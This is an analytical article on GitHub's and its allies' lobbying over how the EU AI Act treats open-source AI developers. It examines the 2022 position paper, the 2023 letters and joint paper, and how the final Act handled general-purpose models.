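# GitHub's AI policy advocacy and the 2023 open-source letter on the EU AI Act

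## GitHub's early lobbying on the AI Act, 2021 to April 2023

GitHub is a website where programmers store code, track changes to it and work on it together. It hosts much of the world's open-source software, which anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose, and a good deal of the code behind modern AI. Since 2021 the company has lobbied for AI laws that spare the people who develop and share open-source AI, first in Brussels and later also in the United States. Its best-known intervention is a policy paper, "Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act", which it published on 26 July 2023 with Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future. The press called the paper an open letter. By July 2023 GitHub had been working on the Act for two years and had already put its main arguments to lawmakers in a position paper, a speech and a letter.

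### The company and its spokespeople

Microsoft owns GitHub. When it announced on 26 October 2018 that it had completed the purchase, it promised that GitHub would "operate independently", but also said that GitHub's new chief executive would report to the head of Microsoft's cloud and AI group (Microsoft, 2018). GitHub, which asked lawmakers to regulate volunteers lightly, therefore belongs to one of the largest sellers of commercial AI. Its arguments may still be right, but its ownership is a reason to check who would have gained from each request.

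Four people did most of the speaking for GitHub. Thomas Dohmke, chief executive from 2021 to 2025, gave the speech. Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer, made the company's case in the press, including in Fortune in July 2023. Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager, explained GitHub's position to reporters, including those at Tech Brew (2023), and Mike Linksvayer ran the developer policy team. In its July 2023 blog post *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, GitHub described itself as having "represented the open source community in EU deliberations" since the Commission introduced the Act.

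### When a free upload counts as a product

The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). ChatGPT had been released a week earlier (McKinley, 2023, *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence*). The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, which allowed the three institutions to begin the trilogue, their closing negotiation.

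The Commission wrote the Act as product law. A company takes on duties when it places a product on the market or puts it into service, which means supplying it for first use. This is easy to apply to a toaster but harder to apply to AI, because what people share is often not what people use. An AI model is an architecture plus the numbers ("weights") that training has produced, and it does nothing until somebody adds more software. An AI system is the model together with that software, connected to users or data. Lawmakers and lobbyists also spoke of AI components, meaning anything used to build a system, such as code, data or a model.

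Under the Council's draft of September 2022, a researcher who put a model on GitHub for anyone to download could have been placing a product on the market. The draft, which GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022) quotes, defined "making available on the market" as any supply that forms part of a commercial activity, even if the supplier charges nothing. Whether a free model was on the market therefore depended on what counted as commercial activity. A student's thesis project was presumably safe, but a start-up that gave a model away to win customers for something else was much less clearly so.

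The Council had made this more pressing in May 2022, when its French presidency circulated a text that also covered general-purpose systems, which do widely applicable things like recognising images or speech. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that the definition included systems released as open-source software. The Commission's proposal had regulated risky uses of AI, such as hiring, but under the French text the developer of a model could have duties before anyone had used it.

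Alex Engler made the case against this in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), a Brookings commentary that GitHub later linked to. (The commentary disclosed that Google donates to Brookings, a Washington think tank.) Engler argued that the Act would regulate a model anyway once somebody used it for hiring or in a dangerous product, so extra duties on its release would add legal risk but little safety. He imagined a company whose product had failed disastrously suing the volunteers whose model it had built on. The Council offered two exemptions, but Engler thought neither would work. One covered models used only for research, but open-source developers want people to use what they make. The other covered developers who ban and prevent misuse of a general-purpose model, but nobody can prevent misuse once the files are on other people's computers.

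If developers lose control of a model when they release it, that is a reason not to give them duties they cannot meet, but it is equally a reason for a regulator to want some checks before release. Engler answered that rules on applications are enough. Such rules cover a firm that sells hiring software, but they do much less about someone who runs a downloaded model at home to produce disinformation, a worry Engler mentioned only briefly.

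### The position paper of October 2022

On 20 October 2022, GitHub presented its own demands to lawmakers in that seven-page position paper. It based its argument on a description of AI software as a stack of six layers, with an example for each.

| Layer | What it does | GitHub's example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Lets people or other software interact with the system | Streamlit |
| Model serving and monitoring | Runs the model and feeds it data | TensorFlow Serving |
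| AI model | The artefact that comes out of training | GPT-NeoX |
| Training and evaluation | Manages the training and tests the result | Sacred, Fairlearn |
| Algorithm selection | Specifies the algorithm to train | StyleGAN 2 |
| Infrastructure management | Spreads the computation over many processors | Kubernetes |

GitHub claimed that none of these layers is an AI system by itself. For example, the non-profit research group EleutherAI gave away GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters. People who download it get a very large file of numbers and cannot type a question into it. If a software firm adds the serving code and an interface and sells the result as a tool for sorting job applications, the firm has supplied the missing layers and chosen the use that makes the system high-risk. By GitHub's reasoning, the duties should begin with the firm, and EleutherAI should have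 none.

This is a fair description of who decides what, but a weaker test for a law, because the missing layers are easy to supply. Free software provides them, including the programs in GitHub's own table, while training a large model takes expertise and a lot of money. The test also cannot distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one, because every model file does nothing until someone runs it. GitHub's example also shows that the layers are easy to confuse. EleutherAI used the name GPT-NeoX for both a model and training software. GitHub put GPT-NeoX in the model row but linked to a repository of training code, and Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe it as the software library with which they trained their models.

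GitHub derived five recommendations from the stack. First, it wanted the recitals to state that code and pre-trained models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which guide courts but are not binding. GitHub also wanted to restore a recital from the Commission's proposal under which suppliers of software, pre-trained models and the like should cooperate with the providers of AI systems. It changed the wording so that only *commercial* suppliers would have to cooperate, and only in proportion to the risk. According to GitHub, the Commission's original had clarified that such suppliers were not making an AI system available on the market. That reading is generous, because the Commission had called them "third parties", which may suggest that they are not providers, but had not said so explicitly.

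GitHub next asked lawmakers to amend a binding article. The Council's draft exempted research and development, and GitHub wanted it to specify that this included "the sharing of free and open source software code and AI models". With this addition, anyone could release an open model as research, regardless of its size or who had paid for it.

GitHub also asked the Council to delete a paragraph that applied the duties for general-purpose systems even to pre-trained models that the user would fine-tune, or train further on their own data. GitHub argued that fine-tuning is development, so a model that has yet to be fine-tuned is not a finished product. For cases where something went wrong, it pointed to a directive on AI liability, which it called "adequate" for general-purpose models. But in 2022 the directive was still only a proposal, and liability applies only after someone has been harmed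 and gone to court. The paragraph GitHub wanted deleted did not mention open source, so removing it could have helped companies that sell closed pre-trained models as much as EleutherAI.

GitHub's most carefully limited request was for an explicit open-source exemption. It built on a text from the Parliament's legal affairs committee, under which the Act would not apply to open-source AI systems until someone put them into service. Under GitHub's amendments, the Act would still cover high-risk systems, whether or not anyone paid for them, and any system for which someone took payment, including payment for hosting or technical support. GitHub wrote that it did not want to create a "perverse incentive" to label software open source to avoid the Act. However, developers would not have to help a company that later built a high-risk product from their work.

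These four recommendations would have protected developers. The remaining one would have protected GitHub itself, by making clear that platforms for sharing code, "including GitHub", are not distributors. The Council's draft defined a distributor as anyone in the supply chain, apart from the provider and the importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. In the version that the European Parliament (2024) adopted in 2023, a distributor of a high-risk system must check that it bears the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules) and comes with its documents, hold it back if there is reason to think it breaks the rules, and withdraw or recall it if necessary. A shop with a few hundred products can do this, but it would have been much harder for GitHub, where 83 million developers could upload whatever they liked.

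GitHub compared itself to a logistics company that carries parts between businesses, and it cited the Commission's proposal for a new product liability law, which would exempt online platforms that are mere intermediaries. The comparison is reasonable for most of what GitHub hosts, but it doesn't fit a repository that contains a complete system, such as a ready-to-run program for sorting job applications. Platforms could also lose the exemption GitHub cited if they didn't meet its conditions, whereas GitHub proposed no conditions for itself. GitHub's exposure was also smaller than its request might suggest, because the distributor's duties applied only to high-risk systems and the Commission had already written that the Act would not change the existing rules on intermediaries' liability.

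None of this makes the request improper. Requiring GitHub to vet uploads would also have affected developers, and other hosts such as Hugging Face would have had the same problem. But the request is the only point in the paper where GitHub discussed its own legal position, and the company said it wrote the paper "in support of this community".

### Dohmke in Brussels

On 3 February 2023, Dohmke took the argument to the EU Open Source Policy Summit in Brussels. He told the audience it was the first time he had spoken about public policy. The central claim of the prepared text, GitHub's *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI*, was that the "compliance burden should fall on entities shipping products." Dohmke said open-source developers should be exempt from the Act because they are often volunteers, many working two jobs, and have no compliance departments.

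This was blunter than the position paper, which had kept paid and high-risk open-source systems within the law. The argument also fits some open-source AI much better than the rest. Dohmke's main example was Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from text. By his own account, it came from researchers at a Munich university with the support of an open-source collaborative, a German non-profit and two companies. Training had cost more than 500,000 euros, and whoever paid for it could probably have afforded the compliance paperwork too. His argument better describes the volunteers who later improved the model until it ran on a smartphone.

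Dohmke also said that open source adds up to 95 billion euros to the EU's GDP. The figure comes from a study he credited to OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank that signed a letter alongside GitHub two months later. It covers open-source software in general, before the wave of open AI models, so it is little help in estimating what the AI Act might cost. The Parliament still put it into a recital.

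### The April letter

The Parliament negotiators' draft of 23 March 2023 contained an open-source exemption. The Act would not apply to open-source AI components unless a provider placed them on the market or put them into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned system, or one with transparency duties, such as a chatbot. A recital added that putting components on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market or putting them into service. This was close to what GitHub had wanted, but the exemption's last sentence excluded "fundamental general purpose AI models" and referred to a new Article 28b, which listed the duties of their providers.

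Eight organisations asked for the removal of that sentence on 14 April 2023, the date given in Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023). Besides GitHub they were:

- EleutherAI
- Hugging Face, a French-American company that hosts AI models and datasets
- LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes image and text data for training
- Creative Commons, known for its copyright licences
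- Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia
- OpenForum Europe
- Open Future, a European think tank

They wrote to four members of the Parliament who were working on the Act: Brando Benifei, Dragoș Tudorache, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss.

The full text, Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, is moderate in tone. The signatories called much of the draft "well-reasoned" and accepted rules for commercial and high-risk systems. They agreed that general-purpose AI needs scrutiny, and argued that open models make this possible because academics and regulators can examine them without asking the company that made them. They did not discuss what follows when someone other than a researcher downloads the same model. They also raised GitHub's own concern, writing that the exemption made it clear to users of Hugging Face and GitHub that sharing components does not mean "making it available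 on the market". The draft recital covered placing on the market and putting into service, which are the acts of a provider. It was less explicit than the letter about making available, which is what a distributor does.

To show what Article 28b would mean in practice, the signatories wrote that EleutherAI had recently released 154 models for each of 16 model architectures, and that registering each one in the EU's database would take "nearly 2500 registrations". The multiplication is correct (16 times 154 is 2,464), but it does not establish that there were 2,464 models to register.

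EleutherAI built Pythia so that researchers could study how language models change as they learn. Biderman and colleagues used eight architectures of different sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and trained each on two versions of the same data, producing 16 models. For each model, they saved 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from a single training run. They saved one before training began, ten more during the first 512 steps, and then one every thousand steps up to step 143,000.

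So the example works only if every checkpoint is legally a separate model, which is hard to believe for some of them. The sixteen that the team saved before training had learned nothing, while the text that the Parliament adopted that June defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale". The next ten in each run come from the first 0.4 per cent of the training. Providers would also have had to register the model's trade name and keep its information up to date, which suggests one entry that follows a model through its versions. On this reading, Pythia's 16 names would need 16 entries. The signatories could have replied that each checkpoint is a separate download, that the duties applied before a provider made a model available, and that no one had defined where one model ends and the next begins. The missing definition was a real gap in the draft, but the signatories presented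 the worst case as the consequence of Article 28b.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have since answered the question for the final Act. A model's life begins when its large pre-training run starts, and anything the original provider does to it afterwards is part of the same model, "never a new model" as the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), puts it. By that rule Pythia is 16 models, though it may include no general-purpose models at all. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the Commission generally looks for more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training before treating a model as general-purpose. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The largest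 Pythia has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, a fifth of the threshold. The guidelines interpret a different text from the April 2023 draft, so they cannot show that the signatories misread it, but they do show that the problem had a simple solution that did not require exempting open models altogether.

The stronger objection was to the rest of Article 28b. Registration was among its lighter duties, and a small non-profit would have had to meet the heavier ones 16 times, or perhaps even 2,464 times.

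On 11 May 2023, two European Parliament committees adopted a report that still excluded these models, now called foundation models, from the open-source exemption. Paul Keller criticised the result the same day in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), but he no longer asked for what his organisation had requested four weeks earlier. He now wrote that the rules for foundation models should cover open models, with basic duties for everyone and further duties for models that companies sell or deploy at scale. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Foundation models remained outside the open-source exemption.

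## The joint paper of July 2023

Six organisations published the joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, six weeks after the Parliament's vote. All six had signed the April letter. Wikimedia and OpenForum Europe had also signed the letter but did not join them in publishing the paper.

EleutherAI and LAION had the most to lose, because they trained foundation models and gave them away. EleutherAI had released more than two dozen language models with donated computing time, and LAION had trained openCLIP, a series of models that match images with text. GitHub and Hugging Face depended on people continuing to upload such work. According to the paper, GitHub hosted nearly 1.8 million machine-learning repositories and Hugging Face over 250,000 models. Several hundred open models met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model.

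Creative Commons and Open Future did not train AI models. In a post with the same title as the paper, Creative Commons wrote that it was especially interested in how copyright law applies to generative AI. Open Future contributed the central idea, the two levels of duties that Paul Keller had proposed in May. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had less to gain than it might seem, because it sold access to closed models and the signatories were content for every duty the Parliament had written to apply to commercial models.

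### What the Parliament had adopted

Those duties were in Article 28b. In the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), the article binds anyone who makes a foundation model available on the market or puts it into service, even "under free and open source licences". The right-hand column below shows where the signatories wanted each duty to apply.

| Paragraph | What the provider must do | Joint paper's proposal |
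|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law; document those that remain | All foundation models |
| 2(b) | Use only datasets under appropriate governance, checking their sources and biases | All |
| 2(c) | Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Some |
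| 2(d) | Reduce energy use and waste, and make consumption measurable | Some |
| 2(e) | Write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions | All |
| 2(f) | Set up a quality management system | Some |
| 2(g) | Register the model in an EU database | Some |
| 3 | Keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years | Some |
| 4 | For generative AI: tell people they are dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of copyrighted training data | All |

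Much of this was vague. Open Future had pointed out in May that the article used the word "appropriate" six times, which left small developers to guess how much testing was enough.

The Parliament had also adopted provisions that favoured open-source developers, but they did not fit well with Article 28b. The open-source exemption in Article 2(5e) still left out foundation models, but recital 12a, which explained the exemption, listed models among the things people share under open-source licences. Under recital 12b, uploading a component to an open repository still did not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. Sharing might become commercial, though, if the developer charged for the component or for technical support, used personal data in certain ways, or ran "a software platform through which the provider monetises other services". That last condition could have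 applied to Hugging Face whenever it released a free model on its own site. Recital 12c freed developers from having to help companies that used their components, and encouraged developers to publish model cards, which describe what a model is for and where it fails.

It was therefore unclear whether Article 28b bound a non-profit that uploaded a foundation model and did nothing else. Under the article, an open-source licence made no difference, but under recital 12b, the upload did not trigger the duties. Open Future had noticed the conflict in May. Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, also pointed out in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that the binding articles lacked the recitals' protection. A recital cannot override an article, so a cautious lawyer would have told EleutherAI to assume that the duties applied.

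### The case for openness

As they had in April, the signatories argued that openness makes AI easier to scrutinise. With ordinary software, the source code is usually enough to explain what a program does. A trained model's behaviour also depends on its data, its training method and the tests its developers chose. None of these is visible in the finished system, but outsiders can check them if the developers publish them. BigScience, the research project behind the multilingual model BLOOM, released it with a search engine for the training data, so anyone could look for private information or test questions the model had already seen. Researchers had also corrected misleading performance claims by rerunning the tests on open models.

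The signatories also argued that open models increase competition. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, but adapting one is cheap, so a group that gives a model away lets many small firms into the market. The signatories pointed to models for Spanish, Basque, French and the Nordic languages, which Europeans built while commercial developers concentrated on English. They also reported that, of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and start-ups, and two to large technology companies. This is good evidence that small developers build things with AI, but weak evidence about who trains foundation models, since a popular project may well be an interface or a tool.

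BigScience shows how varied "open" development is. It involved over 1,200 researchers in more than 30 working groups and ran for a year on a French public supercomputer, with support from companies including Hugging Face. Such a project could have found someone to handle compliance. BLOOM's licence also forbids certain uses, so the model probably would not have counted as open source under the Act.

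The signatories cited two other EU laws then under negotiation, on cybersecurity and product liability, as legal precedent. The drafts exempted free, non-commercial software and placed the duties on the manufacturer who builds it into a product. The comparison is useful, but the signatories' own account of AI weakens it. If reading an AI system's code does not reveal how it will behave, the downstream company may not be able to check a model as it would check software, and it will need something from the original developer.

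The paper's most detailed example of scrutiny was Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into glamorous portraits. In December 2022 a reporter for MIT Technology Review described how it produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, a dataset of images and captions. Because LAION had published the dataset and others had built a search tool for it, the reporter could look up the kind of picture the model had learned from. With a closed model, the reporter could have examined only the app's output.

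The example supports a narrower claim than the signatories made. They wrote that the reporter had identified specific images that "promote this behavior", but a search can show only that such images are in the dataset, which makes it likely that they contributed to the behavior. The search also required access to the training data, which many developers who release a model's weights keep to themselves. Outsiders can't examine those models in the same way.

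LAION-5B became a much worse example in December 2023, five months after the joint paper, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside checks confirmed about a thousand of them. The dataset consists of links and captions, and anyone who trains on it downloads the pictures separately. LAION withdrew it that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

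Defenders of openness can fairly reply that Thiel could check the dataset only because it was public. Outsiders can't run the same check on a closed company's training data, so they don't know whether it is any cleaner. But LAION-5B had been public since 2022, and developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other models on it. LAION could take down its own copy but couldn't recall anyone else's. Public scrutiny comes after release, so it can't replace checks done beforehand.

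The signatories had not asked for it to do so. They accepted paragraph 2(b), which requires a provider to use only datasets subject to appropriate governance. This duty would have applied to anyone who trained a foundation model on LAION-5B, but to LAION only for the models it trained itself. LAION would have remained exempt as the publisher of a dataset, because a dataset is a component and not a foundation model.

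### Four practical objections

The signatories called the quality management system in paragraph 2(f) the biggest obstacle. Such a system usually needs a finished product that sets the standard, and staff who know both the law and the technology. They wrote that a typical volunteer project could not afford this. This is the best of their objections. Their point about staff is strong, because a written procedure is of little use if it is nobody's job to follow it. They are less convincing about the product, because the Parliament wanted a system for ensuring compliance with Article 28b itself and let providers "experiment" with how they met the duty.

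The signatories' objection about auditors was weaker. They feared that paragraph 2(a) would force developers to hire outside specialists, which is costly and, for many models, unnecessary. But the paragraph does not mention auditors. It requires appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts", so the experts are only an example. The signatories also wrote that open models already receive plenty of independent scrutiny. When they sorted the duties, they kept 2(a) for every foundation model and proposed no change to its wording. They may have accepted the duty on a generous reading, but in that case they needed only a sentence of clarification.

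The signatories complained that developers who train on somebody else's computers cannot measure their energy consumption accurately. EleutherAI added in its own announcement that its cloud providers regarded some of the information as proprietary. The difficulty is real, though a company that rents the same computers would have it too. The duty was also lighter than the signatories suggested. It would not have applied until European standards existed, and under paragraph 2(d) providers would have had to make consumption measurable but not to report a figure. Requiring cloud providers to hand over the data would have solved most of the problem. Elsewhere in the paper, the signatories even listed "the ability to better track the cost of training" among the benefits of open development.

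The objection to keeping records for ten years was mainly about who would be responsible for them, since storage is cheap. Open-source groups often form for one project and have no legal existence. EleutherAI was a group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became an organisation, and if it had broken up in that time, nobody would have been left to answer a regulator. This is a good point, but it also counts against the risk assessments that the signatories were willing to require of everyone, because a group with no legal existence is just as hard to hold to those.

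### The five recommendations

The signatories asked lawmakers to define "AI component", a term on which the whole exemption depended, but offered no definition themselves. They wanted the Act to make clear that developing open-source components together and sharing them on public repositories does not subject developers to its requirements. They also supported the Parliament's plan for an AI Office to coordinate national regulators, and hoped it would consult open-source developers.

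Article 2(5d) exempted research and testing before a system reached the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The signatories also wanted to allow a limited amount of this, because developers often put a demo online and learn about a model's faults from the people who try it. As Open Future had explained in May, the Parliament included the restriction because civil society groups feared pilot projects that would affect people's rights without the Act's safeguards. The signatories proposed no wording to separate a demo of a language model from a police trial of facial recognition, though the two are easy to tell apart.

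The paper's last and most important recommendation was to divide Article 28b into two tiers. The duties on risk, data and documentation would apply to all foundation models, as would paragraph 4 if they were generative, while the remaining duties would apply only to some. A non-profit in the lower tier would therefore have to assess its model's risks and describe the model properly, but it would not need a quality management system or an entry in the EU database.

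This lower tier is more demanding than it looks. Under paragraph 4, developers of generative models must train them with adequate safeguards against illegal content. That is hard for a company that runs its own chatbot, and harder for a developer whose users can retrain the model and remove the safeguards. The signatories raised no objection, although this seems a more serious problem for open models than energy logging. The reform also doesn't resolve EleutherAI's own complaint that over 5,000 variations and checkpoints of Pythia, about twice the figure in the April letter, would each count as a model. If that were right, the lower tier would still require a risk assessment and documentation for each one.

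The signatories defined the upper tier in two ways. In one passage it covers models that are "commercially deployed or reach a particular threshold meriting additional scrutiny". In another it covers models made available on the market, as well as those that someone puts into service and that exceed a threshold. If a non-profit trained a very powerful model, uploaded it for free and ran no service, the model could be in the upper tier under the first definition because of its power alone. It would not be under the second, because nobody would have supplied it commercially or put it into service. In its announcement of the paper, Open Future left out the threshold and reserved the extra duties for commercial models, which would put even a non-profit's free chatbot with millions of users in the lower tier.

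Under the proposal, only the threshold would have placed heavier duties on a powerful non-commercial model. The signatories left it for the AI Office to set, and did not suggest whether it should be based on users, computing power or something else. They also said little about large companies that give models away, though Meta had released Llama 2 eight days earlier.

The lower tier has a bigger problem. Its duties would begin when a provider put a model into service or made it available on the market. But the signatories also wanted the Act to say that sharing components on a public repository is not a commercial activity, a placing on the market or a putting into service, and they described models as components. Taken literally, these requests would let EleutherAI upload a foundation model without any duties in either tier.

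The joint paper was probably not meant to exempt open-source foundation models entirely. Open Future wrote that it "explicitly does not propose a full-fledged exemption" for them, and Creative Commons also rejected a full exemption. But lawmakers who copied the paper's recommendations into the Act could have created one by accident.

How far GitHub had moved since 2022 depends on whether one reads the lower tier as applying to uploads. In its position paper, GitHub had asked for changes that would have kept most shared models out of the Act altogether. If the lower tier did apply to uploads, GitHub had made a real concession by accepting that even a free model can bring duties for the people who made it. Otherwise, it had conceded much less. GitHub did not announce a change of position. It described its earlier request as a "tailored exemption" and presented the joint paper as a continuation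 of the same work.

### Reaction

Press coverage mostly relied on the signatories' own explanations. VentureBeat covered the paper on the day it appeared and quoted Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, who said that openness should not be exempt from requirements, but that "requirements should not preclude open development". Peter Cihon of GitHub told the site that policymakers had focused on the API model, in which a company keeps its model on its own servers and customers send it requests. Such a company can monitor how people use the model and correct it later, while someone who has published the weights can do neither.

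Five days after publication, Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* repeated two of the signatories' complaints in terms stronger than the law supports. Article 2(5d) only withheld the research exemption from tests in real-world conditions, but Tech Brew described a "proposed ban" on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Tech Brew also reported that developers would have to demonstrate "full control of the development chain", a phrase from the signatories' summary of Article 28b that does not appear in the provision itself. Neither outlet quoted a critic.

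Some organisations wanted the opposite outcome from the trilogue, though they were not replying to the joint paper. One was Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox and so had no general objection to open source. In *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue*, it asked for due diligence along the whole value chain, "starting at the top", and opposed letting original developers avoid responsibility through a disclaimer that forbids high-risk uses. The signatories' two tiers are compatible with much of this if the lower tier actually applies to uploads.

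The position of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research institute, is harder to reconcile with that of the signatories. In an October briefing, it argued that open-source exemptions should not apply to foundation models. It also argued that developers should release these models in stages through "structured access", where people use a model through a service the developer controls, at least until regulators better understood how the models behave. EleutherAI could have written a risk assessment and still published its weights, but under structured access it could not have published them until regulators were satisfied. The signatories' case for openness partly addressed this concern, because outsiders learn more from a model they can inspect directly. But the signatories again did not discuss people who download a model to misuse it. Creative Commons did acknowledge in its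 own post that open-source AI can "make harmful uses of AI more accessible to more people".

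## What the final AI Act gave open-source developers

The trilogue ended with an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, the Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Negotiators had dropped Article 28b and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, roughly what the Parliament had called foundation models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes exemptions for developers who release AI systems, general-purpose models and tools under open-source licences, but warns that they are "not blank cheques".

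| Joint paper's recommendation | Result | What the Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define "AI component" | Half adopted | A description in Recital 103, but no binding definition |
| 2. Keep the development and sharing of open components outside the Act | Half adopted | Article 2(12) exempts most open-source AI systems and Article 25(4) spares most components; under Recital 103, hosting is not monetisation |
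| 3. Create an AI Office that consults open-source developers | Office adopted | Article 64 places it in the Commission |
| 4. Allow limited real-world testing under the research exemption | Refused | Article 2(8) excludes it; Articles 2(6) and 60 offer narrower routes |
| 5. Divide the duties for foundation models into two tiers | Adopted with different duties | Articles 51, 53 and 55, with relief for open models in Articles 53(2) and 54(6) |

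The AI Office was the easiest request to grant, because the Parliament had already proposed one.

### Sharing a model

Recital 103 describes open-source AI components as the software and data of an AI system, including general-purpose models. A model therefore counts as a component, but this matters less than it did in 2023 because Article 2(12) exempts open-source *systems* and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

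Lawmakers also accepted the premise of GitHub's oldest argument, that a model alone is not an AI system. This appears in Recital 97, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions. GitHub had concluded from the same premise in 2022 that the people who train a model should have no duties, but the negotiators still included duties for model providers.

The final Act gave the signatories less protection for uploads than the Parliament's text would have. Under the Parliament's recital 12b, putting a component on an open repository did not count as placing it on the market. The final Act's recital 103 provides only that doing so "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". A developer who earns nothing from a component can still be placing it on the market, because the Act covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity. In its July 2025 guidelines, the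 European Commission (2025) gives a model's first upload to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. A university laboratory could still argue that its upload is not commercial, and the Commission calls for case-by-case assessment, but the Commission's example would count against the laboratory.

The outcome was better for GitHub itself. Under the guidelines, a model's provider is whoever uploads it, not the site that hosts it. Article 2(5) of the Act does not change the EU's existing liability rules for online intermediaries. Neither the guidelines nor the Act fully settles whether a host could be the distributor of a complete high-risk system. GitHub had asked lawmakers in 2022 to rule that out.

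A less obvious problem is that Article 25(4) requires a company that builds a high-risk system to agree in writing with the suppliers of its parts on the information and technical access they will provide. Recital 89 explains that people who publish open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the rule requires a firm that downloads an open model to sort job applications to sign a written agreement with whoever trained it. GitHub had tried to prevent this in its position paper. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Article 53(2), which exempts the same developer from giving downstream companies any documentation.

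### Research and demos

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", as the Parliament had wanted. The signatories had worried about how this would affect the online demos that developers use to find a model's faults. The Act still allows these demos under its ordinary rules. For a chatbot demo, the main rule is to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

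Hartnett (2024), in *State of Open*, considers a harder case, in which someone tests an open-source emotion recognition system in real-world conditions before placing it on the market. She finds it complicated to work out the duties of the provider and of the organisation using the system. Separately, Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems according to a plan, which suits a company preparing a product better than a volunteer with a demo.

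The signatories did get the Council's research exemption, which they had praised. Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pythia looks like a good fit because EleutherAI designed it for research, but anyone may use an open-source model commercially, which makes a "sole purpose" harder to claim. A research-only licence would strengthen the claim, but the model would then no longer count as open source, so some developers may have to choose between the research and open-source exemptions.

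### Two tiers with different contents

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others.

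Open models below the upper tier are exempt from the first two duties in Article 53. Non-EU providers of these models also don't need to appoint a representative in the EU, which helps American non-profits such as EleutherAI. These obligations are lighter than those the signatories had offered to accept.

| Duty | Lower tier in the joint paper | Open models without systemic risk in the Act |
|---|---|---|
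| Assess and reduce risks | Yes | No |
| Use datasets under appropriate governance | Yes | No |
| Write technical documentation | Yes | No |
| Build in safeguards against illegal content | Yes, if generative | No |
| Summarise the training data | Yes, the copyrighted part, if generative | Yes, all of it |
| Adopt a copyright policy | No | Yes |

Lawmakers justified the waiver in Recital 102 by arguing that a model is already transparent if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. This isn't convincing, because the waived documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which nobody can learn from the weights. The joint paper made the same point in 2023 and added that a successful open-source project needs detailed documentation anyway. A better defence of the waiver is that the authorities would have seen the documentation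 only on request, so volunteers would often have written documentation that nobody read.

Copyright is the only area where open-source developers got no relief. According to Recital 104, this is because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how they complied with copyright law.

The negotiators also decided that computing power alone can put a free, non-commercial model in the upper tier, even if it has an open licence. The joint paper had left that question open. The signatories had wanted the AI Office to set the threshold, but lawmakers wrote it into the Act and gave the Commission the power to change it.

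Some of the signatories' models are not general-purpose models. Pythia falls below the Commission's threshold of 10²³ operations. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a general-purpose model must also be able to generate language, images or video. LAION's openCLIP models only match images with text, so they probably do not qualify, whatever their size.

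The rules are less favourable to BLOOM. It has 176 billion parameters, and training it on 366 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²³ operations. Its restrictive licence also rules out the open-source exemption. Under the guidelines, the coordinator is usually responsible for a collaboration like BigScience.

### One non-profit under the rules

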